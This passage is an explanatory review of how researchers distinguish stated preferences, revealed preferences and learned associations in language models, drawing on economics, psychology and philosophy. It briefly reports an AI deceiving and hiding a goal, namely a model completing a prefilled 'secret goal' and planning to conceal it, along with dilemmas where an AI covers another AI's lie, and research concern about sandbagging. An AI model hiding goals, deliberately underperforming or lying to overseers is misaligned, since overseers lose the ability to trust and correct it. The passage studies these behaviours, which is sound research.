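# Stated and revealed preferences in language models, and how to tell a preference from a learned association

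## Stated preference, revealed preference and learned association

Economists and psychologists find out what people want either by asking them, which gives a stated preference, or by observing what they choose between competing options, which gives a revealed preference. Researchers have recently applied both methods to large language models, and the two often give different results for the same model. Both a model's answers and its choices may also only repeat patterns in the text it was trained on, in which case they show a learned association rather than a preference.

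In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked two models which value in every possible pair from a list of sixteen was more important to uphold, and then gave them dilemmas in which the same values conflict. In one dilemma, an AI that monitors research discovers that another AI has been overstating how well an experimental medicine works. Reporting this would be truthful, but helping with the lie would protect terminally ill children who will die without the medicine. If a model says it values truthfulness most and then chooses the lie, it is unclear what it prefers.

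That pair of answers is hypothetical, but similar mismatches appear in the data. Both models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ranked privacy 14th of the sixteen values when asked, but first in their dilemma choices. Either the stated answer or the choice could reflect a model's real priority. Either could also be just the expected response. In the hypothetical pair, the model may speak well of honesty only because developers train assistants to do so, and it may choose mercy only because that is the expected choice in a story about dying children.

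The two answers may not conflict. Someone who ranks honesty above kindness can still think it right to tell one lie to save a child's life, because a ranking doesn't show how much more one value matters than the other. Research on politeness represents these amounts as weights. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) fits an existing account of polite speech to language models. In that account, a speaker balances being informative against sparing the listener's feelings. One set of numbers represents how the speaker weighs its goals, and another number represents the balance it wants to appear to strike. A kind lie then reflects the speaker's weights, and a speaker can tell one while still caring a good deal about honesty.

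There is some evidence that what models say about honesty matches how they behave. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models lie, found that models that more strongly value honest actions over dishonest ones lie less often. The correlation is moderate and holds between models, so it does little to predict what one model will do in one dilemma. Within a single model, principles can be quite unstable. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, had three models answer as followers of one ethical school at a time, varied the framing of each scenario, and translated the replies into formal logic to look for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the school and the scenario. The largest model had only 20 billion parameters, so the figure may not hold for the leading systems.

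### Three levels of elicitation

Researchers elicit preferences from language models at three levels. In an abstract statement, the model ranks values or outcomes in general, such as truthfulness above protection. In a scenario choice, it picks an action in a described situation, such as the medicine dilemma. In a performed choice, it must then do what it picked. For example, in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered models pairs of tasks and had them name one on the first line of the reply and start on it underneath.

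Everyone calls the first level "stated", but usage of "revealed" varies. Chiu's group, whom later work often follows, apply it to scenario choices, which they describe as what models actually chose. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, do the same with trolley problems and investment decisions, and Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, with diagnoses of patients described in a prompt. Wang and colleagues reserve "revealed" for performed choices. They argue that a model reading about a runaway trolley has no reason to think it is steering one and faces no consequences for its answer. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, call scenario choices "enacted" values instead, but that term could also refer to performed choices.

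The objection has force, though perhaps less than it would with people. A man who says he would jump into a river to save a stranger faces none of the danger of jumping. A model, however, receives both the imagined trolley problem and the real task as text, and answers both in text. The second level, hypothetical choice, differs from the third, performed choice, because a performed choice commits the model to doing the chosen task. Whether that work is a burden to a model is an open question. Still, the two levels provide different evidence under the name "revealed preferences", and a finding reported under that name means little unless the reader knows which level it comes from.

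Nottingham, who works on the gap between stated and revealed preferences, lists text-based games and logs of real conversations as two places to find choices outside experiments of this kind. The companies that run the models hold most of the logs, which is one reason so much of the research relies on invented scenarios.

### Where a model's answer comes from

Developers first train a network to predict what comes next in a very large body of documents, which produces a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates what this prediction can require with a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to work out what David wants and what he would do about it. A base model therefore learns to write many characters, or personas, each with its own likes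 and aims.

In post-training, the next stage, developers give the model dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjust its parameters to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. When someone then types a question into a chatbot, the model by default produces the reply it predicts for this character. Marks and colleagues think much of an AI assistant's behaviour follows from the Assistant's traits, though they are unsure how complete this explanation is.

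Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* that the preferences a model displays may belong to its persona. When they instructed a model to play an evil character, the values it placed on different tasks were weakly negatively correlated with the Assistant's. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the Assistant persona's hold on a model as "somewhat fragile", since deliberate prompting and the drift of some ordinary conversations can both move the model away from it. A survey of a model's preferences therefore primarily measures the preferences of whichever persona is answering.

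Even with the character fixed, the same question can get different answers because the text is produced by sampling. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. At a temperature of 1, the draws follow the model's probabilities, so a model that gives "truthfulness" a probability of 70% will answer that way about seven times in ten. Near zero, it will do so almost every time. Wang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, while Huang and colleagues sampled at or near zero. This difference affects what one can conclude from the answers, since a low temperature makes a preference of 51 to 49 look unanimous.

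Other sources of variation have nothing to do with chance:

- **Wording.** Huang and colleagues ran five versions of each prompt. Scores on a standard values questionnaire varied by 9.3% of their average from version to version, and scores from scenario choices by 2.5%.
- **Order.** Some models favour the first or the second option whatever it says. In six of the twenty models that Wang and colleagues tested, this position bias was strong enough for one slot to win about three times in four between equally attractive questions.
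- **Room to think.** Models answer more honestly if they reason first, according to *Think Before You Lie* (2026). Chiu and colleagues, on the other hand, saw little change in three models' value rankings when they allowed more reasoning. Both can be true, since a ranking of sixteen values can stay put while the share of honest answers rises.
- **The permitted answers.** A forced choice allows only A or B. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let 24 models also reply that two values mattered equally or that it depends. Depending on the model, between 48% and 100% of the abstract comparisons then ended without a winner.

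The last result applies to the honesty case, because a model that says it puts truthfulness first may have been unable to say anything else.

### Preference or pattern

Training text is full of people saying what they like and stories about what AIs want. A model can draw on both to state a preference without having one that guides its other behaviour. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning for it, with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips" and went on to plan how to keep this hidden. A machine devoted to making paperclips is a stock figure in writing about AI takeover. Claude's post-training would not plausibly reward such a goal, so the model most likely supplied the kind of secret an AI in a story would have.

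Choices that look like preferences are open to the same suspicion, even when they fit together well. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that models show coherent preferences when asked to pick between pairs of options, but do not produce better work when good work would bring about an outcome they say they prefer. The quality of the same models' output did change when they were told to try harder, when they were given a role to play and when a request looked harmful, so they were able to vary their effort.

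A model's denials that it has preferences are no more reliable than its claims to have them. Anthropic once published principles for training Claude that included an instruction to favour the response "least likely to imply that you have preferences, feelings, opinions". A model trained that way will tend to say that it has no preferences whether or not it has any.

A learned association is a tendency to give an answer because certain words go together in training text, and it may not guide behaviour once the words or the situation change. A genuine preference, in a working sense, is a disposition to favour an outcome, and it survives rewording, gives way when keeping to it means giving up enough of something else, and shows up in several kinds of behaviour. In the honesty case, the tests are whether the model still picks the lie when the example involves pensioners instead of children, or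 when it has to lie in twenty reports instead of one, and whether it distorts the truth when it writes a real report.

A preference can be learned and still be a preference, in models as in people. A child whose parents praise honesty and punish lying may grow up to be an honest adult, and nobody thinks the upbringing makes the honesty fake. How a disposition arose is a separate question from what it does now. Post-training could in principle install a preference that fully meets the working definition, and Gilg and colleagues think that preferences shaped by post-training and prompting already influence much of what models do. Text prediction alone might also produce something that partly meets the definition. People write about which lives they envy and which bargains they find fair, and a model trained on enough of this writing could end up making consistent trade-offs.

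A gap between a model's stated preferences and its choices does not show that it has no preferences, unless one would conclude the same about people. Huang and colleagues gave 47 people and ten models a values questionnaire and a set of everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The correlation between the two measures was 0.41 for the people and 0.32 for the models. When a dilemma was repeated with its options in a new order, the people gave the same answer only 69% of the time. Gu and colleagues expected models to show a gap because they learn from text written by humans, including its inconsistencies. This makes a gap hard to interpret, since a model with human-like preferences would show one and so would a model that was only good at mimicking people.

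### Why researchers want to know

The most immediate reason to study models' preferences is to predict what models will do once people rely on them. A model that favours some tasks or causes may give some users better help than others, for reasons the users cannot see. When a model advises on a diagnosis, it matters how heavily it weighs a missed illness against a false alarm, and asking it is a poor way to find out. Yamin and colleagues found that all the models they tested struggled to describe the weighting that best explained their own decisions. For prediction, the difference between a preference and an association does not always matter, since an association that holds in every situation the model will meet predicts its behaviour well. The difference matters more in new situations, where the association may no longer hold.

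Researchers who want to detect unintended goals also need to know whether a model acts on its preferences without being told to. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, note that developers may not know what preferences they have instilled. They are concerned with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. A model can sandbag for a goal of its own only if its preferences affect its behaviour unprompted. In the five models they studied, preferences showed up reliably in the models' advice but not in the quality of their work. Chiu and colleagues hope to use values as an early warning of risky conduct, which also depends on the values carrying over from the test to untested situations.

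The third reason is the welfare of AI systems. Some philosophers think that if a model can have preferences that are satisfied or frustrated, its interests may deserve weight. Wang and colleagues name this among their motives but take no position on whether models experience anything. The origin of an answer matters most here. A model that says it dislikes a task may be reporting a preference, or it may be writing what a character in its position would say. Someone deciding whether the model is owed anything needs to know which it is, though someone forecasting its behaviour can often ignore the difference.

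## How economics and psychology compare what people say with what they choose

Economists long distrusted what people say about their preferences and tried to work from choices alone. Psychologists began by asking people about their attitudes but found that the answers often failed to predict behaviour. Some psychologists also studied how to tell a preference from an association, which is the problem that matters most for language models.

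### Preferences inferred from purchases

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to study consumers without asking them what they like. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, her purchase reveals that she prefers the first. Testing this theory takes at least two purchases, because whatever she buys is by definition what she preferred. If her preferences have stayed the same, she should not later buy the basket she rejected when she can still afford the original one.

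Suppose that on Monday apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and a man buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On Tuesday apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and he buys 4 apples and 2 pears. He spends 10 each day, but at each day's prices the other day's basket would have cost only 8, leaving him 2 to spend on more fruit. If he prefers more fruit to less, Monday's purchase implies that he prefers Monday's basket to Tuesday's, and Tuesday's purchase implies the opposite.

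Economists have turned this idea into a series of axioms. The weak axiom rules out direct contradictions between two purchases, like the man's. The strong axiom also rules out longer cycles, in which a shopper prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, is less strict because it allows for indifference. A cycle violates it only if at least one of the rejected baskets was strictly cheaper than the one the shopper bought. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that the theory also has to assume that people want more of something, because a person who was indifferent between all baskets could buy anything without contradicting herself.

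Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function explains all of them. A utility function gives every basket a score that rises with the amount of each good, and it explains a purchase if the shopper could not have afforded a basket with a higher score. To check this, a researcher looks for a utility u for each purchased basket and a positive number λ for each day, which represents the value of an extra unit of money on that day. For every pair of days s and t, these must satisfy:

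u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s on day t − cost of basket t on day t)

In the example, Tuesday's basket would have cost 2 less than Monday's basket on Monday, so its utility must be at least 2λ lower. But Monday's basket would have cost 2 less than Tuesday's basket on Tuesday, so its utility must be lower than that of Tuesday's. No numbers can satisfy both conditions.

Because the theorem holds in both directions, GARP captures everything the theory predicts about a set of purchases. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using such theorems to test AI systems without human labels, since a system that passes cannot fail a further test of the same standard on the same data. He also stresses that a system can pass and still have bad goals.

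Real shoppers are rarely perfectly consistent, so Afriat proposed a measure of how close their choices come, the critical cost efficiency index. A researcher multiplies every budget by the same fraction, then works out which baskets the shopper could have afforded. The index is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. The man spent 10 each day and rejected baskets that would have cost 8. If his budgets shrink to 8, neither rejected basket is strictly cheaper than the budget, so the contradiction disappears. It returns at any budget above 8, so his index is 0.8. A consistent shopper scores 1.

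Many papers interpret an index of 0.8 to mean that the shopper wasted 20% of their income. This happens to be true for the man, who could have bought the same two baskets for 16 instead of 20 by swapping the days. But Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, gives another pair of purchases where the index is also 0.8 and swapping would save 35%. He recommends a narrower reading, that there is some consistent set of preferences under which the shopper could never have done better with 20% less money. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the index on similar grounds and treats its interpretation as straightforward.

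The index can miss instability, which is more worrying for anyone looking for stable preferences. Echenique describes two imaginary shoppers, Alice and Bob, who switch between the same two sets of tastes. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates between them, but both score 0.8.

A high score can also come from following a very simple rule. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 budgets each. For each budget, people divided points between two accounts at a set exchange rate, knowing that only one account would pay out and that both were equally likely to be the one. The average index was 0.881. Someone who put every point into the same account each time would score a perfect 1, even though this often means choosing the more expensive account for no reason. Because the accounts differed only in their labels,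 the researchers recomputed the index after adding a mirror image of every choice, with the accounts and prices swapped, and the average fell to 0.733.

The same check matters for language models, because a model with position bias can look perfectly consistent until someone swaps the options. Models can score well (GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in budget tests that Andrews reviews), but researchers can't tell why from the score alone.

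Participants in the Dutch experiment who scored one standard deviation higher on the consistency index had, on average, 15–19% more household wealth, even after Choi and colleagues controlled for income and education. This makes it more likely that the task measured a real trait and not just skill at the task.

### Choices that vary from one occasion to the next

Under the axioms, every slip counts as a contradiction, but people often choose differently when they face the same options twice. Random utility models allow for this by assuming that each option has a fixed score plus noise that varies between occasions, and that the person picks the option with the highest total.

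The most common version assumes that the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Let d be the score of option A minus the score of option B. If A's noise on some occasion is t, the person chooses A when B's noise is below t + d, which has a probability of exp(−exp(−(t + d))). The overall probability is the average of this over all values of t, weighted by how likely each one is. With the substitution s = exp(−t), the average becomes the integral of exp(−s(1 + exp(−d))) from zero to infinity, which gives:

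P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Under the logit formula, two options with equal scores are each chosen half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability of choosing A is 0.73. It rises to 0.88 with a gap of 2 and 0.95 with a gap of 3.

Several well-known ranking methods are variants of this formula. In the Bradley-Terry model, each option has a positive strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength is the exponential of the score, this is exactly the logit formula. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model with normally distributed noise, which gives slightly different probabilities. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, note that the two models usually fit data about equally well. Elo ratings, which rank chess players, use the logit formula on another scale,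 where a score gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 points. After each game, both players' ratings change in proportion to how surprising the result was. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) describes Elo as a way of learning the scores of a Bradley-Terry model one result at a time.

These models will produce a ranking from any set of choices, even when the choices have no consistent order. Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each in 80% of trials. The Bradley-Terry model then gives all three options the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, far from the actual 80%. A list of scores is therefore evidence of a preference only if the model also predicts the choices well, preferably for pairs that the researcher left out when fitting it. One way to test this is to compare the odds. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, the model implies that A beats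 C by 6 to 1, which the researcher can check against the actual choices.

The scores also have no fixed unit. A choice probability of 0.73 can come from a weak preference with little noise or a strong preference with a lot of noise. For a language model that answers with a single token, a researcher can double every gap between scores by halving the temperature, without changing the model. Ratios of gaps are more meaningful. If an extra year of life is worth 0.5 on the scale and an extra €1,000 is worth 0.1, the year is worth €5,000, and this figure stays the same when the noise changes.

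### Surveys and hypothetical bias

A clean lake has no market price, so economists usually have to ask people what it is worth to them. In contingent valuation, they ask directly how much someone would pay. In a choice experiment, they offer several options with different features and prices, such as a cleaner lake with a higher tax, and fit a random utility model to the answers. Dividing a feature's score in the model by the score of one unit of money then gives how much people would pay for that feature.

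The main worry about such surveys is hypothetical bias, which John List and Craig Gallet defined in 2001 as the difference between hypothetical and actual statements of value. Their meta-analysis of 29 experiments found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about three when no money was at stake. Later estimates are mostly lower:

- James Murphy and colleagues found a median overstatement of only 35% in 2005.
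- *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* used 462 observations from 87 studies and arrived at a factor of two.
- Kanya et al. (2019) found that stated values were on average 3.2 times the actual ones, with ratios between 0.7 and 11.8. When they pooled the studies statistically, the factor fell to 1.79.

Some of the disagreement comes from a few very large ratios, which raise the mean more than the median. The bias also seems to depend on the subject. Engler, Gutsche and Ziegler (2025), in *Does the willingness to pay for sustainable investments differ*, ran one choice experiment with real incentives and one without, among more than 2,100 investors in Germany and France. The investors without incentives were not willing to pay significantly more for sustainable investments than those with incentives.

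Researchers often warn people about hypothetical bias before they answer, but these warnings do not reliably reduce it. In *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga examined twelve articles that tested such warnings and published the wording, and only three of the articles found a clear benefit.

A null result like that of Engler and colleagues is weak evidence about experiments that measure the effect of some change. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, gives the example of a sustainability label on food. People might offer the same average price for unlabelled food whether or not they actually have to pay, but respond more strongly to the label when they don't. In data from three earlier experiments, the bias in the average and the bias in the effect sometimes had opposite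 signs. Studies of language models often measure effects of this kind, such as how much a choice shifts when a prompt mentions children. These effects could differ between imagined and real tasks even if the model's average answer is the same in both.

### Making it pay to be honest

A design is incentive-compatible if people do best by choosing what they really prefer. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed one in 1964 that is now standard. A participant names the most she would pay for a mug, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the amount she named, she buys the mug at the drawn price. If it is higher, she buys nothing.

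Suppose the mug is worth €6 to her. If she names €8 and the draw is €7, she pays €7 for something worth €6 to her. If she names €4 and the draw is €5, she misses the chance to buy it for €5. Naming €6 avoids both mistakes, and because her answer does not affect the price she pays, she gains nothing by bargaining. The Dutch experiment used another common device, in which the computer picked one of the 25 rounds at random and paid only for that one, so participants had reason to treat every round as if it counted.

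Studies that Fitzgerald reviews find that real stakes also tend to make choices less noisy, although researchers have measured this inconsistently. It is less clear what would count as a real stake for a language model. The mug experiment works because the experimenter can safely assume that people want to keep their money. A researcher can't make a similar assumption about a model, because the experiment is partly meant to find out whether the model wants anything. The researcher can still make a choice consequential, for instance by giving the model the task it picked, but this is incentive-compatible only if the model cares which task it gets.

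### Why choices can mislead too

Choices are not a perfect guide to what people want either, even when a lot of money is at stake. In *How are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), Beshears, Choi and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences, which explain what someone does, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. The two can differ because people make mistakes, fail to pay attention or believe false things.

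Their clearest example is retirement saving at four American companies. When employees had to sign up for the savings plan, between 25% and 43% had joined after six months. When the companies enrolled everyone automatically and let people leave, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. Employees could choose either option under both rules, so most of these choices probably didn't reveal how much they wanted to save. When employees had to make a decision, with no default, enrolment was between these two levels.

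False beliefs can also make a choice a poor guide to preference. Many workers put retirement money into their own employer's shares, and in surveys workers on average rated such shares as less risky than a diversified fund. A worker who holds them may dislike risk as much as anyone else but be wrong about which investment is riskier. To infer a preference from a choice, a researcher has to know what the chooser believed about the options. The same is true for language models, since a model may choose a harmful action because it has misread the situation.

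Associations can also drive a person's choices. Some people prefer the taste of Pepsi in blind tests but buy Coke, which decades of advertising have linked with family, friends and small-town America. Beshears and colleagues do not think this is necessarily a mistake, since people may enjoy the drink more when it comes out of a Coke bottle, in which case the association has become part of what they like. The blind test still separates a preference for the taste from a preference for the brand.

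In other cases a person has conflicting preferences at different times. Suppose exercise takes 4 units of effort on the day and brings 6 units of benefit the day after, and someone gives half weight to anything that isn't immediate. When she plans next week's exercise, she halves both numbers, so the plan is worth 3 − 2 = 1 and she decides to go. When the day comes, she halves only the benefit, so going is worth 3 − 4 = −1 and she stays home. Both decisions are sincere and follow from the same way of weighing time.

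Because of such cases, the economists think self-reports deserve some weight. About 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had tried and failed in the previous year, stopping for at least a day. It would be odd to conclude from their smoking that they did not want to stop. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that revealed preferences are not automatically better than stated ones. Economists sometimes estimate the value of a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. But the people who take these jobs may not be typical, the jobs differ in other ways, and few people are good at judging small changes in the risk of death.

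### Attitudes and behaviour

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time of widespread prejudice against Chinese people. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one refused to serve them. Six months later LaPiere wrote to ask the establishments whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, more than 90% said no.

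The study, which LaPiere published in 1934, became a standard example of the gap between what people say and what they do, but it has serious flaws. The person who answered the letter was often not the one who had served the couple. About half of the establishments did not reply. LaPiere, who was white, was usually with the couple, who were well dressed and spoke fluent English. The letter asked about an unspecified group, and many owners probably pictured somebody quite different. It also asked what they would do, which is a prediction of behaviour more than an attitude. The replies and the visits may therefore have measured different things.

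In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed several dozen better-controlled studies and found that the correlation between attitudes and behaviour was rarely above 0.3 and often close to zero. Some psychologists took this as a reason to give up on attitudes. In 1977 Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein offered an explanation for the weak correlations after reviewing more than a hundred studies. Attitudes predicted behaviour well when the question matched the act's target, context and time, and poorly when researchers asked about something general, such as religion, but measured one specific act.

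Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard demonstrated this in 1979 with a study of women's use of the contraceptive pill over two years. The correlation with use depended on what they had asked about:

| Attitude towards | Correlation with using the pill |
|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 |
| Birth control pills | 0.32 |
| Using birth control pills | 0.53 |
| Using birth control pills during the next two years | 0.57 |

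A general attitude can still predict how people behave across many acts. Fishbein and Ajzen found in 1974 that attitudes towards religion correlated only weakly with most single religious acts, but above 0.6 with the total across a hundred acts. Any one act also depends on other things, such as whether a person lives near a church, and these influences tend to cancel out over many acts.

These findings apply to comparisons between a model's abstract statements and its choices in scenarios. Whether truthfulness matters more than protection is about as general a question as one about birth control, while whether to expose a fraud that protects dying children is very specific. Even a model with perfectly stable preferences might therefore show a low correlation between its statements and its choices. It would be fairer to ask the model beforehand what an AI should do in that kind of case, or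 to compare its ranking of values with its choices over a large and varied set of dilemmas.

### Preference reversals

Two measures of preference can disagree about the same options. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People first chose between the bets in each pair, and later named the lowest price they would accept for each bet.

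Many participants chose the safe bet but then set a higher price on the risky one, so their choices and prices implied opposite preferences. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this every time they chose the safe bet. Asking people for a price probably focuses them on the amounts of money, so they start from the $16 prize and do not adjust enough for the low chance of winning it. When choosing between the bets, they give more weight to the probability.

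Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern in a Las Vegas casino, where people played with their own money. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless answers or weak incentives had produced the result, and in 1979 they ran experiments designed to discredit it. The reversals persisted with real payments. Neither hypothetical bias nor a gap between words and deeds can explain them, because both the choice and the price had consequences.

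Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when they need to answer a question, rather than reporting one they already had, and that the type of question influences the result. If this is right, two measures of a model's preferences may disagree partly because their questions take different forms. A researcher can check this by eliciting the same preference in two ways, for example by asking the model to choose between two outcomes and separately asking how much it would give up for each.

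### Whose associations does a test measure?

Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced the Implicit Association Test in 1998 to measure attitudes that people might not report. Participants sort words and pictures as fast as they can with two keys. In one round of a test about race, they press one key for Black faces and pleasant words, and the other for white faces and unpleasant words. Another round reverses the pairing. If someone is faster when white faces share a key with pleasant words, Greenwald and his colleagues take this as a sign of an automatic preference for white people.

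But Andrew Karpinski and James Hilton argued in 2001 that the result could also reflect associations that the person has picked up from the surrounding culture without agreeing with them. In one of their experiments, what people said about apples and candy bars predicted which of the two they took, while their test scores did not. In another, participants saw many word pairs that linked old people with good things and young people with bad ones. This changed their scores on a test about age but not the attitudes they reported.

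Michael Olson and Russell Fazio tried to separate the two kinds of association in 2004. They called associations "extrapersonal" if they are in a person's memory but play no part in how the person evaluates the thing. Someone with a peanut allergy, for example, knows that most people like peanuts, and a test that asks her to sort words into "pleasant" and "unpleasant" may pick up this knowledge. Olson and Fazio replaced the labels with "I like" and "I don't like", and stopped telling participants when they had made an error, because error messages imply that everyone agrees on a correct answer. In two experiments, white participants showed less racial bias on the new version than on the original. In two others, scores on the new version correlated more strongly with the attitudes and intentions people reported.

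Brian Nosek and Jeffrey Hansen disputed this interpretation in 2008. They suggested that labels such as "I like" lead people to think about what they like while they sort, which makes the implicit test more like a fast questionnaire. Its scores would then be expected to correlate more highly with reported attitudes. They also found that scores on the original test were related to people's own attitudes and hardly at all to what those people thought the culture believed. In their view, an association in someone's head belongs to that person wherever it came from, and it may influence behaviour even if the person rejects it.

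The dispute over language models is similar, with training text in place of culture. A model's stated preference may be like the allergic woman's knowledge that most people enjoy peanuts. Asking the model "what do you like?" instead is unlikely to settle the matter, because post-training has taught it how an assistant answers questions about itself. It would be more useful to ask separately what most people would choose or what a typical AI character would say, and then check which answer better predicts the model's behaviour in another task.

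### Habits and goals

Animals cannot say what they want, so psychologists had to infer from behaviour alone whether an animal acts to get a particular outcome. A rat may press a lever because it wants food and has learned that pressing produces it. Or pressing may be a habit, triggered by the sight of the lever because food followed pressing in the past. As long as the food keeps coming, both explanations predict the same behaviour.

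Outcome devaluation distinguishes a preference from a learned association. In an experiment Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981, rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet and received another kind for free. The researchers then fed the rats one of the two kinds away from the lever and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill, repeating this until the rats refused that kind. Finally, they returned the rats to the lever but gave them no food.

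Rats that had developed an aversion to the pellets they used to earn pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free pellets. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. The final stage had to be run without food, because if pressing had still produced pellets, the rats could have learned on the spot that it now led to something unpleasant. Without pellets, they could only combine their earlier learning that pressing produced this food with their later learning that the food was bad.

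Adams reported in 1982 that after he devalued the food, rats with 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less, but rats with 500 kept pressing. With more training, the same behaviour had apparently changed from goal-directed to habitual. This shift is harder to produce in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to create habits through extra training had all failed.

A version of this test for language models would change what an outcome is worth while leaving the familiar cues in place. In the medicine dilemma, a model might choose to help with the lie because doing so would protect the children. A researcher could keep the dying children in the story but add that the medicine has no effect on survival. If protection is the goal, the lie achieves nothing, and the model should report the fraud. If it still chooses the lie, its choice probably depends on the association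 between dying children and mercy. The researcher should add the new fact without hinting at what to do, for the same reason that the rats received no pellets.

A model that passes this test may still not have a preference of its own. It may have worked out what a caring character would do once the medicine turned out to be useless, as a good novelist could for a character whose aims she does not share. The test rules out a simple link between words and answers, but not a skilful imitation of someone with goals. Ruling out imitation requires evidence from behaviour in which the model is not asked, openly or implicitly, to portray anyone's choice.

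### Tests for an apparent preference

Applied to language models, these methods yield eight tests:

1. Offer many overlapping choices at different costs and look for contradictions. Repeat each choice with the options swapped, so that a fixed rule such as "always pick the first" does not pass as consistency.
2. Repeat the choices, fit a random utility model and check whether it predicts pairs that it has not seen.
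3. Compare imagined choices with choices that have consequences, including how strongly each responds to a change in the prompt.
4. Remove defaults, and check that the model has understood the options and holds no false beliefs about them.
5. Match the question to the behaviour in target, action, context and time, or compare a general statement with a large number of varied acts.
6. Elicit the same preference in two ways, such as a choice and a price.
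7. Ask separately what most people or a typical AI character would choose, and see whether this predicts the model's behaviour better than what it says about itself.
8. Make the outcome worthless without changing the cues that usually go with it, and see whether the choice changes.

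## What philosophers require of a genuine preference

Some philosophers hold that a preference is just a pattern in what someone chooses. Others think it is a state inside the chooser that produces the pattern, so tests like the eight above can only provide evidence for it. A language model could meet one standard and fail the other. Even if it met both, we would need separate evidence to settle whether it feels anything when it gets what it prefers, or whether anybody owes it consideration.

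### Preference as a pattern of choice

In the tradition Samuelson began, "she prefers apples to pears" can be read as a summary of what a shopper would choose. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pointed out that such summaries are unreliable unless the observer knows how the chooser sees her options. A polite guest takes an apple from a bowl that holds two, but takes nothing when only one is left. If the observer considers only the fruit, she seems to prefer an apple to nothing and also nothing to an apple. Her preferences are consistent, because she wants an apple but doesn't want to take the last one.

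The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that a choice reveals a preference only to someone who already knows what the chooser believes. In his example, Romeo drinks poison beside a sleeping Juliet, when he could have waited for her to wake and run away with her. He drinks it because he thinks she is dead, not because he prefers death to a life with her.

Similarly, when a language model recommends treatment for a patient who may be ill, we can't infer its preference without knowing how probable it thinks the illness is. Let p be the probability of illness, M the harm of missing an illness and F the harm of treating a healthy person. Treatment is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. A recommendation to treat therefore implies that the model counts a missed illness as at least nine times as bad as a needless treatment if it puts the probability at 10%, but only as at least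 equally bad if it puts the probability at 50%. For this reason, Yamin and colleagues ask models for their probabilities as well as their decisions before inferring any preference. This method works only if the models act on the probabilities they report.

Johanna Thoma defended revealed preference theory against this kind of objection in 2021. She accepts that economists need some facts about the chooser's mind to describe the options, for example that Romeo is choosing between death and a life without Juliet. But she argues that preferences over those options can still be just patterns of choice. If she is right, the evidence for a preference in a language model is a regular pattern of choices plus an independent check on how the model represents the options. This standard is lenient, because a learned association that steered choices regularly enough would count as a preference. The only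 remaining question would be how far the pattern extends.

### Cheap utility functions and weak preferences

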